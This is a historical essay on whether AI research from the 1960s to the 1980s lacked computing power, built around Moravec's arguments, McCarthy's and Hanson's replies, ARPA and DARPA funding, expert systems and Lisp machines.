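McCarthy's arithmetic leaves out the work of finding the operations, which Moravec described in 1978 using his programs for the Stanford cart. A program took several minutes per picture, and he often had to process tens of pictures before he could tell whether a change had helped, so one trial took hours. Many promising ideas would have made the program another 10 or 100 times slower, stretching a trial to days or weeks. One was to take pictures much more often than once every two feet the cart moved. He was almost certain that some of these ideas would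 improve the results, and they needed little extra programming, but he could not reasonably try them.

At 160,000 seconds per picture, a trial on twenty pictures would take 37 days on a PDP-10 or about a week on a KL-10, with nobody else using the machine. A researcher who needed a hundred trials to get the operations right would need a PDP-10 for ten years or a KL-10 for two. A program that learned its operations from thousands of examples would be even less practical. McCarthy had shown that Moravec had no brute-force solution to vision. Whether a faster computer would have helped Moravec find one was still an open question, and McCarthy had partly conceded this.

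Moravec kept the disputed sentence about brute-force solutions in the 1978 version.

### How silent was the field?

Moravec wrote that in the early days of AI, many people suspected that existing machines were much too small, but hoped that clever mathematics and improving technology would soon make up the difference. Computers then improved tenfold every five years, but the results stayed "embarrassingly sparse". He took this as a sign that the remaining gap was enormous. A sceptic could draw the opposite conclusion, that computing power was not what held AI back. Moravec said that his colleagues had instead avoided the whole question.

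He was at least partly right about the early days. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and three colleagues acknowledged in 1955 that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they added that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity", and blamed their inability to write programs that made full use of the machines.

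In the 1970s AI researchers did ask their sponsor directly for faster computers. In a 1970 letter from Stanford University, McCarthy warned Lawrence Roberts at ARPA of a "computer capacity crisis". It was especially acute at Stanford, where picture-processing programs were just coming into regular use. He wanted permission to build a computer ten times as fast as the PDP-10, with parts costing slightly less than $100,000.

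In *C.ai*, a group at Carnegie Mellon designed a shared computer for AI with at least 100 times the power of a PDP-10 (Bell, Freeman and colleagues, 1971). Allen Newell was one of the fifteen authors. ARPA paid for the study, and its representatives discussed a draft with people from MIT, Stanford, SRI and other institutions. The group noted that processor speed limited many AI programs. The first reason they gave for everyone using the PDP-10 was that it was the only computer a research group could afford.

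These researchers did ask for more computing power, but only 10 or 100 times as much, to run the kinds of program they already had or planned. By Moravec's estimate they needed a million times as much, so even a hundredfold increase would have left them short by a factor of 10,000. He thought his colleagues avoided the idea that their goal was so far beyond what their machines could do.

### Four reasons for saying nothing

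Moravec gave four explanations. He named no one and cited no documents, so each depends on what other evidence can be found.

Wishful thinking would be the right explanation if researchers had good reason to suspect a huge gap and assumed it away because they wanted early success. The Dartmouth proposal partly fits this, since it raised the problem and dismissed it in the same sentence, without estimating what the brain's functions would require. McCarthy gave no estimate either when he wrote in 1976 that existing computers could be enough. But even after machines had become much faster, McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, still believed that the computers of thirty years earlier had been "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". By then he had nothing to gain from defending the PDP-10, so the simplest reading is that he meant it. Moravec was optimistic too, and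 expected to have the necessary hardware by 1986.

The feeling that nothing could be done has much better support, because Stanford tried to get a faster computer and failed. In July 1972 ARPA granted money for a later version of the machine that McCarthy had proposed. In January 1973 a review committee found the design technically adequate as far as it could judge, according to Lester Earnest, the laboratory's executive officer. ARPA's Steve Crocker then asked the laboratory not to build it. *Decommitment of the Processor Project* (Earnest, 1973) records that Crocker cited delays and "a changing technical environment". Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which had made the laboratory's existing computer, was reportedly designing a machine that might come within a factor of two of the speed of Stanford's.

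Earnest asked whether the laboratory could spend the money on DEC's current, improved model instead, and Crocker said that was impossible. The laboratory gave up $200,000. Earnest finished his letter at two in the morning, when 22 people were using the computer, and noted that the daytime load almost always exceeded 40 jobs. In December 1974, the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Proposal for Supplementary Capital Equipment Funding* asked for $130,000 to buy more memory. The laboratory still had a single processor of the original PDP-10 model, and some of its memory dated from 1966.

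After this, people at Stanford had reason to think that asking for a machine a million times faster was pointless. But their experience better explains why they would be discouraged than why they would stay silent about the shortage. Earnest protested at length in writing and asked ARPA to help find another solution. Someone with a large enough budget could also have bought a faster machine. By Moravec's figures, the largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10 and cost around $10 million. That was 20 times the price of a new PDP-10, so they offered five times as much computing per dollar.

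Fear of losing money is the most damaging of the four explanations, because it implies that researchers hid something they knew. To prove it, a historian would want a private letter admitting the gap and advising against mentioning it, or a draft proposal from which someone had removed the admission. Beyond Moravec's testimony, the evidence is circumstantial. One example is *Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Defense*, an August 1973 draft in McCarthy's files, written for the readers whom such an admission might have alarmed. Its introduction attributes the difficulty of building on AI's early results to careless experiments and the lack of a general theory of how to represent information, and does not mention slow computers.

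Fear would explain that omission, but so would McCarthy's sincere opinion, as he had been giving the same diagnosis since 1955. Researchers had also complained to ARPA about their computers in 1970, 1971 and 1973, but a laboratory that asks for a machine ten times faster implies that results will follow soon after delivery. Admitting to a millionfold shortage implies that the sponsor may wait decades, which would have been risky under Heilmeier's demand for midterm tests. Moravec does not seem to have had to keep quiet, since he wrote his essay at a laboratory that depended on ARPA and thanked McCarthy and Earnest in it.

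Moravec used "scientific snobbery" to describe the wish of many of AI's most influential people for the field to resemble theoretical physics. They hoped to discover the laws of intelligence, which would then make it easy to build an efficient machine. He thought they looked down on the idea that AI was an engineering problem of scale and complexity that gradual improvement could solve. He asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had first searched for universal laws of rocket construction.

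Other documents confirm that the attitude existed. The 1973 draft described general mechanisms of intelligence that people could study scientifically, and even considered the name "intelligencology". It divided AI into "core" problems, such as representing knowledge and searching efficiently, and "shell" problems, whose solutions depended on the core. The shell included perception, learning and moving about in the world, the subjects that needed the most computing power. Moravec recalled McCarthy's joke that AI was waiting for two Newtons and three Einsteins. In 2007 McCarthy still thought that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to equal a person, its programmers have not understood the task. He compared competitive computer chess to geneticists breeding fruit flies for races.

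It is harder to establish whether this was snobbery. The draft stressed that shell problems were no less important than core ones, and anyone impressed by the combinatorial explosion had a technical reason to prefer better methods to faster machines. Hanson said in 1998 that many AI researchers had long avoided vision, speech and chess because they saw that computing power limited those fields, and had chosen problems where they thought knowledge was the limit. If he was right, these researchers knew about the shortage and planned their careers around it. They would have had little reason to talk about it, since they believed it affected other people's problems.

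Moravec's emphasis changed over time. In the 1978 version he repeated the points about wishful thinking, helplessness and funding, but left out the passage on snobbery. He added that, as a result, AI research had centred on computers "less powerful than absolutely necessary". Twenty years later he told Hanson that the disbelief of McCarthy and others was a minor reason for AI's lack of computing power, and that the major one was that the field had never had enough money for a supercomputer. This answers a slightly different question, because researchers may have had other reasons for not mentioning the shortage. But it gives more weight to budgets, for which the documentary evidence is strongest, and less to his colleagues' motives.

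### How Moravec's hopes changed

Looking back on his predictions in 2004, Moravec recalled that he had first written up the estimate in 1974 and that other people found it "horribly pessimistic". He also recalled imagining an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme that would build the computer in about ten years for a few billion dollars. In the 1976 essay, he described no such plan and expected a decade of falling prices to bring the cost down to $1 million. The few billion dollars he remembered is closer to what a million processors would have cost at 1976 prices.

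His expectations then moved back in two stages, according to Moravec.

| When he held the view | Power needed for a human-equivalent machine | What it would take | Expected date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1976 | about 1 trillion operations per second | $1 million of linked processors | 1986 |
| End of the 1970s | no new estimate | a supercomputer, with an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories | late 1990s |
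| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion operations per second | a $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |

By the end of the 1970s Moravec could see that nobody would start an Apollo programme for AI, and by the mid-1980s he doubted that anyone would build even one supercomputer for it. He also recalculated the brain's computing power, this time by comparing the retina's known functions with equivalent steps in computer vision, then scaling up by the number of neurons. The result was ten times his 1976 figure, and he raised it another tenfold in the 1990s.

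Most of the forty-year delay follows from these changes and from the failure of his price forecast. In 1976 he needed a million operations per second per dollar. In the mid-1980s he wanted ten times the power for a hundredth of the money, or a billion operations per second per dollar. At about $10,000 per MIPS, a dollar bought only 100 operations per second, which left a factor of ten million to make up. That is about 23 doublings, or 35 years at the 18-month pace he later gave for the 1980s, which leads to around 2020.

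In 1976 Moravec wanted the field to recognize its "desperate need for more computing" and act on it. Ten years later he was calculating when an ordinary researcher could buy enough computing power for $10,000, without having to persuade a sponsor.

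## 1960 to 1990: whether AI stayed at one million instructions per second

When Moravec wrote his history of AI's computers in 1997, an ordinary personal computer ran at more than 100 MIPS. Programs were reading text and recognizing speech, and robots were driving across country. He attributed the delay in reaching this point to the thirty years AI research had spent at about one MIPS, during which he thought it had "marked time".

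### The same speed at lower and lower prices

Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* names most of the machines, and his *Power and Presence* gives the round prices for the earlier ones. Together, they show the price falling tenfold at each step.

| Period | Typical AI computer | Price | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950s or mid-1960s | one of the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704 | about $10 million | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
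| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid to late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | about $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

The prices are only rough. In 1976, for instance, Moravec had put a new PDP-10 at about half a million dollars.

His two versions also disagree about the early stages. *Power and Presence* places the $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, paid for by the defence money that followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik. In the other version, AI's few centres had the largest computers in the 1950s, but by the 1960s they were using medium-sized machines costing a few million dollars, such as the PDP-1 and PDP-6. Stanford's history fits this second version better. In *SAIL Away*, Earnest (1995) recalled that McCarthy's group at Stanford was using a PDP-1 in 1963 and that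 the laboratory installed a PDP-6 in June 1966. The PDP-1 was so weak that the group connected it to a disk on an IBM 7090 in the university's computing centre and sent its heavy jobs there.

How flat the plateau looks depends on the date assigned to the $10 million machines. By Moravec's doubling times, computing became about 18,000 times cheaper from 1965 to 1990. The price of the typical machine fell 10,000-fold, from $10 million to $1,000, so its speed should have slightly less than doubled. If the $10 million machines belong to 1960 instead, computing became 100,000 times cheaper, and the same fall in price would have allowed a tenfold rise in speed. Moravec's chart also shows AI's computers rising from 0.1 to 1 MIPS around 1960. The plateau is therefore more convincing from the mid-1960s than over the full thirty years.

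### Three generations of computer at Stanford

Moravec's laboratory replaced its computers slowly. SailDart's *Hardware*, a page from an online archive of the laboratory's files, lists three generations of main machine: a PDP-6, a PDP-10 with the original KA processor, and a PDP-10 with the newer KL processor (the KL-10). Stanford kept the old system running until October 1991, then replaced it with a small workstation that, according to Earnest, was much faster.

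Moravec wrote that DEC gave the laboratory the KL-10 because the laboratory had contributed to its design. Earnest also wrote that DEC donated it. He explained that Stanford students had written a program for drawing computer circuits and used it to design a fast processor called the Super Foonly, which "heavily influenced" the KL-10. DEC then used the drawing program for more than a decade. Computer History Wiki's *Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory* describes the machine as a trade for the design work rather than a gift. Moravec dated its arrival to the late 1970s, but DEC's photographs of it at Stanford, catalogued as *PDP-10 testing* (1976), and the equipment list in the laboratory's *Facilities* (1976) show that it was there by November 1976. Three years earlier, ARPA had asked the laboratory not to build a faster processor of its own.

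It is less clear how much faster the KL-10 was. Moravec rated it at 1.5 MIPS and the older PDP-10 at just under 1, but in his reply of May 1976, McCarthy had assumed the KL-10 was five times as fast. If McCarthy's ratio and Moravec's 1.5 MIPS are both right, the older machine ran at only about 0.3 MIPS, and speed rose fivefold over a period that Moravec's chart shows as level. That would have made a real difference to someone waiting for a picture to process, but it is only a little over two doublings, and a hundred-thousandfold improvement takes about seventeen.

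Sharing makes a bigger difference than this. The 1976 list includes 96 displays and other terminals for the two processors, and in 1973 Earnest had reported more than 40 jobs on a normal day. By Moravec's ratings, the two processors together delivered about 2.5 MIPS, so 40 equally busy jobs would each have had about 60,000 instructions per second. The owner of a Sun-3 had roughly sixteen times as much. The VAX was no easier to share. Pratt (1981) repeated in an electronic message the Lisp expert Dick Gabriel's claim that a VAX became unusable when two people ran Lisp on it.

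A patient researcher could still get a whole machine by working at night. In the winter of 1980–81, Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon surveyed the computers that an AI laboratory could buy. In *Computing Facilities* (Fahlman 1980), he listed as one advantage of a personal machine that its owner would no longer have to wait until four in the morning. Moravec's measure, the speed of the whole computer, is therefore fair for a heavy program that ran overnight, but it misses most of the improvement during an ordinary working day.

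The figure of one million instructions per second also leaves out memory. Fahlman complained that programs on the PDP-10 family, with its 18-bit addresses, could address only 262,144 words, and thought this had "seriously impeded the recent progress of AI". The VAX's 32-bit addresses allowed about four billion locations, although a real machine had far less memory and kept most of a large program's data on disk. A laboratory that replaced a PDP-10 with a VAX gained little speed, but its researchers could write much larger programs without cutting them into pieces.

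### Whether funding declined

Moravec wrote in *Power and Presence* that as computing became cheaper, the money available to AI "fell just as fast". This can only be true of the money spent on each machine, because a total budget of $10 million that shrank a hundred-thousandfold would have ended at $100.

Total funding did fall for part of the period. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002), a history of DARPA's later computing programme, the agency's director told Congress in 1981 that its funding, after inflation, had fallen steadily from 1970 to 1976. It was still below its 1970 level in 1979. These figures cover the whole agency, but Heilmeier also kept the computing office's budget flat during his two years as director. Basic research's share of that office's money fell from about 60 percent at the start of the 1970s to about 40 percent in the second half of the decade.

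The National Research Council found that AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, which is compatible with this if the figures were not adjusted for inflation. American prices rose by nearly half between 1970 and 1976, so a laboratory with a flat budget had to pay the same staff more, and delaying the purchase of a new computer was an easy way to find the money. Moravec remembered the main centres of the 1970s as a little shabby and making do with old equipment.

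But cuts of this size can't explain the plateau. A laboratory that loses half its real budget loses one doubling of computing power, or two years of hardware progress at the pace of the 1970s. In Moravec's account, the price of the typical machine fell a hundredfold from the $10 million supercomputers to the VAX, while DARPA's funding fell far less.

Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council. In Moravec's account, researchers were moving from $100,000 machines to $10,000 ones at that time. He conceded that funding improved somewhat early in the decade, and said each research group could spend only a modest amount on computers because the number of groups was growing. The caption in his book saying that machines multiplied "as funding decreased" is therefore misleading about the 1980s.

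### Whether the field grew

There is much better evidence that the field grew. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, looked for signs that AI as a whole had shrunk in the 1970s and found none. Membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), about doubled between 1969 and 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, when it stood at 1,241. By mid-1978 it had reached 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so SIGART's growth did not just reflect the growth of computing. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977.

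Haigh argued that a few famous laboratories felt any slowdown in DARPA's funding most, and that people know the decade through their researchers' later lectures and memoirs. Meanwhile, AI was spreading to many smaller places. This growth contradicts the story that the field collapsed as sponsors withdrew and researchers left. It supports dilution, because a field that gains people faster than money has less to spend on each person's computing.

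Suppose total spending on AI's computers had stayed the same from 1973 to 1978, while the number of people sharing them grew 2.8-fold, as SIGART's membership did. At Moravec's two-year doubling, computing became 5.7 times cheaper in those five years, so each person could still have had twice as much. At the slower pace that Nordhaus found for the decade after 1975, it became only about three times cheaper, and each person's share would hardly have changed. The growth in users could therefore have used up between about half and nearly all of the improvement. This calculation is rough, because many SIGART members probably followed AI without needing a computer for it, and some of the new centres had their own sponsors.

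The same growth brought in companies, government bodies and universities that had paid little attention to AI. Fahlman saw that many of them were setting up research centres without knowing what equipment to buy. He advised them to budget $50,000 to $70,000 per researcher for computing equipment, and more for robotics. At Moravec's price for a VAX, that would have bought each researcher half to three-quarters of a MIPS.

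By 1990, when computing cost $1,000 per MIPS, the sum Fahlman recommended for each researcher would have bought 50 to 70 MIPS, though not necessarily in one machine. Because his figure is per person, growth in the number of researchers cannot explain why a typical researcher had only one MIPS. Either laboratories spent much less on each researcher's computing than he recommended, or they bought something other than speed.

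Fahlman's advice shows why they might have done the latter. He observed that AI researchers, like other computer scientists, spent most of their computer time editing programs and text, formatting documents and exchanging mail. For this they needed a good screen, a fast network and a machine that other users could not slow down or crash. He expected each person's next machine to be at least about as fast as the KA processor, which whole laboratories had shared. He wrote that after two decades of trying to use every computer cycle productively, the aim in the 1980s would be to make researchers more productive, even if that meant wasting cycles.

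A laboratory that took this advice deliberately divided its computing power among many machines. Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory did so extensively around the end of the 1980s. Shortliffe's *KSL Brochure* listed 43 workstations for running Lisp, 34 of them the same Texas Instruments model. The laboratory also had 80 Apple Macintoshes, which handled much of the routine work. If each workstation ran at one MIPS, the workstations had 43 MIPS in total, but a program written for a single machine could use only one MIPS.

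### Faster machines

Moravec acknowledged that some people had far more than one MIPS for AI. Chess programmers could borrow the largest computers because the matches were good publicity for the manufacturers. He thought that oil companies and intelligence agencies also used such machines to analyse patterns in their data, because the results were so valuable to them. Industrial laboratories were sometimes better equipped as well. In the late 1970s, IBM's speech researchers could use a System/370, one of the company's large mainframes.

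DARPA's computing office also paid for the ILLIAC IV, a supercomputer designed and built at the University of Illinois, with many processors working at once. Roland describes it as the world's fastest computer from its completion in 1972 until its operators shut it down in 1981. It was enormously expensive to build and debug, and very hard to program. People at Stanford's AI laboratory helped create another supercomputer, the S-1, but they designed it for Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory.

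In the early 1990s Moravec had much more computing power than he estimated for the typical researcher. He put the power available to an AI program at one MIPS in 1990, doubling every year, which gives 4 MIPS in 1992. His own desktop computer that year was a 20-MIPS workstation. He had also run learning programs on a few dozen workstations at once, for weeks over the holidays, and said that many others had done the same. This worked for long calculations that a researcher could divide up and leave alone, but it was impractical for controlling a robot day after day, because the workstations' owners complained when their machines slowed down.

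### The typical machine or the largest one?

Which of these computers should count depends on how computing power produces progress. Hanson raised this with Moravec in March 1998. If progress depends on the median researcher's machine, he argued, sponsors could speed it up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing the rest. If it depends on the largest machine available to anyone in AI, Moravec had charted the wrong machines and needed to show that the largest had also stayed at the same speed from 1960 to 1990. Hanson thought that some AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

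Moravec replied that AI laboratories had hardly used their Connection Machines, and that only a few exceptional fields had access to supercomputers. Most supercomputers were at laboratories designing nuclear weapons or at the National Security Agency, which used them to break codes. Even the national weather service had to use cheaper machines. The supercomputers that chess programmers borrowed were mostly machines that manufacturers were testing before shipping them to the weapons laboratories.

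This is a reasonable answer about ordinary access, but he did not list the largest machines that AI researchers used each year, so his evidence for the plateau covers only typical machines. To connect the plateau with slow progress, he also had to explain why the field had not pooled its money to buy a few large computers.

### Why nobody pooled the money

Moravec's main explanation for AI's limited computing power was lack of money. He gave less weight to the leaders' belief that more power was unnecessary, which he thought they had passed on to generations of students. Even if the field had pooled "the few millions" that sponsors spent on it over the decades, he wrote, it could not have bought a serious computer, let alone kept it running.

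This claim is too strong. In 1971, according to the National Research Council, ARPA's computing office committed $3 million a year for five years, or $15 million in total, to a single programme on understanding speech. In 1976 Moravec put the price of the largest scientific computers at about $10 million, so the programme could have bought one and had about $5 million left.

Buying a supercomputer would have been awkward, though, because it would have left $1 million a year for upkeep and for everyone who would program the machine. The actual programme supported major groups at five institutions and smaller ones elsewhere. With a single supercomputer, either most of these groups would have had to close or all of them would have had to share it. So Moravec was right that a typical laboratory could not afford a supercomputer, but the field as a whole could have afforded at least one. The AI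 computer that Carnegie Mellon designed in 1971 would have been shared in this way.

He also gave a political reason. He estimated that if somebody had confiscated the equipment of 99 percent of AI sites and given it to the remaining 1 percent, each of those sites would have had a hundred times as much computing power. But he thought the outcry would probably have cut AI's funding by 90 percent. He gave no evidence for the 90 percent figure, though it is easy to see why sponsors would have hesitated. In a field the size of SIGART in 1978, 1 percent is 35 people. By Roland's account, critics already considered it elitist that DARPA's computing office gave most of its money to a few universities and left the rest of the country with second-rate staff and equipment.

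Hanson answered that concentration was still better by Moravec's own figures. With a hundredfold gain and a tenth of the money, each surviving site would have ten times as much computing power as before. If computing power sets the pace of progress, that is an improvement, and the same logic applied in 1998. He asked whether Moravec endorsed such a plan.

Moravec thought computing power was the main limit on AI at the time, but agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody suddenly gave a few researchers an enormous machine. He expected companies to find the best balance between better computers and more researchers, or "faster typewriters and more monkeys". When a reader, David Villa, asked why nobody would invest $20 million in a supercomputer for AI, Moravec replied that extra money increases computing power only in proportion, while waiting increases it exponentially. He preferred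 to keep working on ordinary machines until about 2020 rather than campaign for a very expensive project that might bring AI a few years sooner.

### How many years pooling was worth

The case for waiting for faster computers depends on how fast they improve. Moravec estimated that concentrating equipment a hundredfold would save about seven years. That is correct if power doubles every year, as he believed it did in the late 1990s, because a hundredfold gain is 6.6 doublings. But his argument with Hanson was about 1960 to 1990, when, by his own account, power doubled much more slowly.

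| Time for computing per dollar to double | Period, according to Moravec | Value of a hundredfold concentration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 1950s to 1970s | about 13 years |
| 18 months | 1980s | about 10 years |
| 1 year | late 1990s | about 7 years |

These figures are based on the assumption that a laboratory without the pooled equipment would keep spending the same amount on computers and so catch up as prices fell. That did not happen during the plateau. A laboratory with a 100-MIPS computer in 1976 would have had computing power that typical AI researchers got only in about 1997, when personal computers passed 100 MIPS. If Moravec was right about the plateau, he greatly underestimated how much pooling would have helped the few who received the machines.

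### A model with 1,000 researchers

Ten days into the exchange, Moravec turned his intuition into a simple model. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year and that a standard computer with its support costs the same, for a total of $200,000 per equipped researcher. In year 1 the standard computer runs at 100 MIPS, while human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a million times as much. The cost of computing halves every year, and a computer that costs twice as much is twice as fast.

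With 1,000 researchers, the programme costs $200 million a year. It can't succeed until the standard computer is a million times faster, which takes about 20 doublings, so Moravec put success in year 20. In his other scenarios, most of the researchers lose their jobs and the rest get larger machines. He described the second scenario as firing half the researchers and using the money to double everyone else's computing power.

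Moravec's scenarios, however, leave part of the $200 million budget unspent, because he kept computer spending at $100 million even as he cut the number of researchers. With 500 researchers, salaries take $50 million and computers $100 million, which leaves $50 million. Spending that on computers too would give each researcher three times the standard power instead of twice. The last column below gives the dates if the whole budget is spent.

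| Researchers | Power of each machine | Yearly cost | Moravec's date | Date with the full budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | standard | $200 million | year 20 | year 20 |
| 500 | 2 times standard | $150 million | year 19 | about year 18.4 |
| 125 | 8 times standard | $112.5 million | year 17 | about year 16.1 |
| 10 | 100 times standard | $101 million | year 14 | about year 12.4 |

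Moravec rounded the last row up from 13.4. Spending the full budget would bring the date forward by at most another year, because even twice the money buys only twice the computing power. The omission makes his scenarios look slower and much more expensive than they would be. His ten researchers would finish six years early for about half the yearly cost of the original thousand.

Moravec did not believe the remaining researchers would finish in time. He estimated only when the hardware would be fast enough, and in each scenario he assumed that they would have made all the necessary discoveries by then. He compared AI research to evolution, which works by trial and error, and thought ten people could not try enough ideas in the time available. He wrote that many contributions depend on luck, and that luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

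He also saw little immediate use for an early success. In year 14 a human-level machine would cost $10 million a year to run, which few applications could justify. At his rate of price decline, the cost would take six to seven years to fall to $100,000, in about year 20. Ten successful researchers would thus show several years earlier that human-level AI was possible, but most people would be able to afford it at about the same time as in the first scenario.

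Hanson called this the start of a model, but said it left out how many trials success would take, what each trial cost, and how the number of trials depended on the number of researchers. He said it needed a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs produces. Here the output would be successful trials per year, and the inputs would be researchers and the speed of their machines.

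The choice of function can reverse the conclusion. Suppose 1,000 researchers each run one experiment a day on a standard machine. If the number of experiments each can run rises in proportion to computer speed, ten researchers with machines a hundred times as fast also run 1,000 a day, and the field loses no experiments by dismissing the other 990. But if a person can devise and study only five experiments a day, the ten run 50, and the field loses 95 percent of its experiments.

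In the 1970s, a single trial with the Stanford cart took hours, so Moravec was far below any such human limit, and some pooling would probably have helped research like his. The benefit would have ended once he spent more time thinking of changes than waiting for results, but neither man had data on where that point was.

Hanson ended with the opposite extreme, in which adding workers never made each of them less productive. In that case, he wrote, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

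## The 1980s: money returns, but goes to expert systems and special machines

AI research was still short of computing power after its funding recovered in the 1980s. By Roland's account, DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on research towards machine intelligence between 1983 and 1993 through its Strategic Computing programme. The programme's budget exceeded $100 million in each of the fiscal years 1986 to 1988, about ten times the price Moravec gave in 1976 for one of the largest scientific computers. Yet the scheme that bought computers for the programme's researchers spent only about $15 million from 1984 to 1992. Individual projects paid for other machines, so total spending on researchers' computers was higher, but most of the programme's money went into new kinds of computer, new software and military demonstrations.

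### What Strategic Computing paid for

Worry about Japan helped release the money. In 1982 Japan started its Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build computers for logical reasoning that would use many processors on a problem at once. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, appealed to Congress's fear of losing the lead in computing and to the Reagan administration's plans for a stronger military.

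Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme and ran DARPA's computing office, AI's main sponsor, estimated that intelligent software would need about a thousand times more computing power to keep up with events in the real world. This was a milder version of the argument Moravec had made seven years earlier. Kahn doubted that conventional supercomputers could improve that much, because faster circuits gave off more heat and signals lost time travelling along the wires. He put his hopes in parallel computers, which divide the work among many processors.

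Kahn wanted to improve the technology broadly and let the uses follow. According to the Good Science Project, Cooper thought nobody could sell such a plan in Washington, so he centred the proposal on three military products. The Air Force would get a Pilot's Associate to advise fighter pilots, the Navy a planning system for its commanders, and the Army a self-driving vehicle. Work on these products and on the computers that were supposed to run them began at about the same time.

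In fiscal 1987 the programme had $102.3 million. Parallel computers received $20.7 million of this and AI research $22.9 million, leaving nearly $59 million for everything else, including chip research and the military products. DARPA's two contracts for the Pilot's Associate totalled $22 million, and the first phase of the vehicle cost more than $13 million.

The 1986 budget for parallel computers was nearly $40 million in January, but federal deficit cuts had brought it below $25 million by August. The AI budget fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million. With less money for parallel computers, DARPA bought fewer prototypes, which delayed software for them, and some of the military projects did not get the machines they had expected.

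Federal spending on AI as a whole also shifted towards products. Three-quarters of the increase between 1984 and 1988 went to applied research, according to the National Research Council. About 60 percent of Strategic Computing's funds went to industry. Heilmeier's successors had much more money to spend on the practical results he had demanded from AI a decade earlier.

### Expert systems and the knowledge bottleneck

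Sponsors found expert systems the easiest AI product to imagine. An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's facts and rules to a narrow subject. Many people regard DENDRAL, Feigenbaum's chemistry program, as the first. The main parts of an expert system are a store of knowledge and an "inference engine" that applies that knowledge to each case.

Expert systems did not need special hardware. Feigenbaum's group began DENDRAL on an IBM 7090 that had about 130 kilobytes of memory and performed at most 100,000 FLOP per second. In 1980 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon delivered a program called XCON to DEC, which used it to work out which parts a customer's computer needed. By the mid-1980s DEC estimated that XCON was saving it $40 million a year. Teknowledge, which Feigenbaum had co-founded, sold a $12,000 tool for building small expert systems on an IBM personal computer, which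 probably cost less than the software.

Feigenbaum concluded from DENDRAL that a program's success depends above all on how much expert knowledge its builders put into it and how good that knowledge is. He called this the knowledge principle. Anyone who accepted it had less reason to pay for faster computers.

MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections, shows why. Its 475 rules took 20 person-years to write. Expert systems of the early 1980s ran 50 to 100 rules a second, so a computer could go through all 475 in five to ten seconds. A machine ten times as fast would have saved a doctor a few seconds per patient but would not have reduced the time needed to write the rules.

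DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules. At the rate MYCIN's rules were written, one such system would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. The agency therefore paid Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two of Feigenbaum's companies, to develop general tools for building expert systems faster. Both companies produced working software, but neither combined all the planned features in one general tool. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow problems, and that AI researchers had found no general principles behind those successes. He told both companies to expect no more money for their tools after their current contracts ended.

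Moravec told Hanson that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by reproducing only conscious human thought. He argued that most human competence is unconscious and would take trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would speed up the gathering of that knowledge, Moravec only restated his general belief in computing power.

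Whether a faster computer helps depends on how a program gets its knowledge. A program that learns from examples, as the neural networks of the later 1980s did, can use the extra speed to learn from more of them, but a faster computer does little to speed up a team that interviews doctors and writes down rules. The builders of expert systems were right about what limited their own method, but this didn't show that AI in general had enough computing power.

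Even expert systems needed fast computers when they had to work in real time. In March 1988 Lockheed tested its version of the Pilot's Associate in a simulated flight. The system handled a stuck fuel valve and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it needed 180 minutes to do the computing for a 30-minute flight. If their speed doubled every 18 months, ordinary computers would have taken nearly four years to become six times faster. According to the Good Science Project, the planners had allowed for this and expected to move the software to parallel machines around 1990, but the system never went into service.

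### Lisp machines

When Strategic Computing began, DARPA's contractors complained more about a lack of computing power than about a lack of any other shared resource. Most research groups still shared large central computers. DARPA responded by buying Lisp machines, single-user computers designed to run Lisp, for many of these groups.

In a Lisp program, the type of a data item, such as a number, symbol or list, is often unknown until the program runs. An ordinary computer needs extra instructions to check the types before it can, for example, add two items. A Lisp machine stored a few extra bits, called a tag, with each item to record its type, and its circuits checked the tags while they did the addition. The hardware also helped find memory that the program no longer needed, so that the program could reuse it.

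DARPA had paid for the original Lisp machine at MIT, and two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machine Inc., grew out of that project. Xerox and Texas Instruments sold rival models. In March 1984 DARPA approved the purchase of 30 Symbolics machines for $2.76 million, about $92,000 each even after a large discount. It later bought 20 of another model for about $55,000 each. By the end of 1985 it had ordered more than 100 Lisp machines for its researchers.

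By early 1986 many of the researchers had changed their minds and were asking for general-purpose workstations, which had become fast enough to run Lisp well and could also run other software. Lisp machines cost three to four times as much, even at DARPA's discount. DARPA bought 23 workstations from Sun Microsystems in February 1986, and by June it had 45 on order. Lisp Machine Inc. failed in 1987, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

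Workstations could beat Lisp machines in the market without matching their speed. At a third of the price, a workstation could run Lisp half as fast and still do more work per dollar. Workstation makers could also spread their design costs over many more customers, while only AI researchers wanted Lisp machines.

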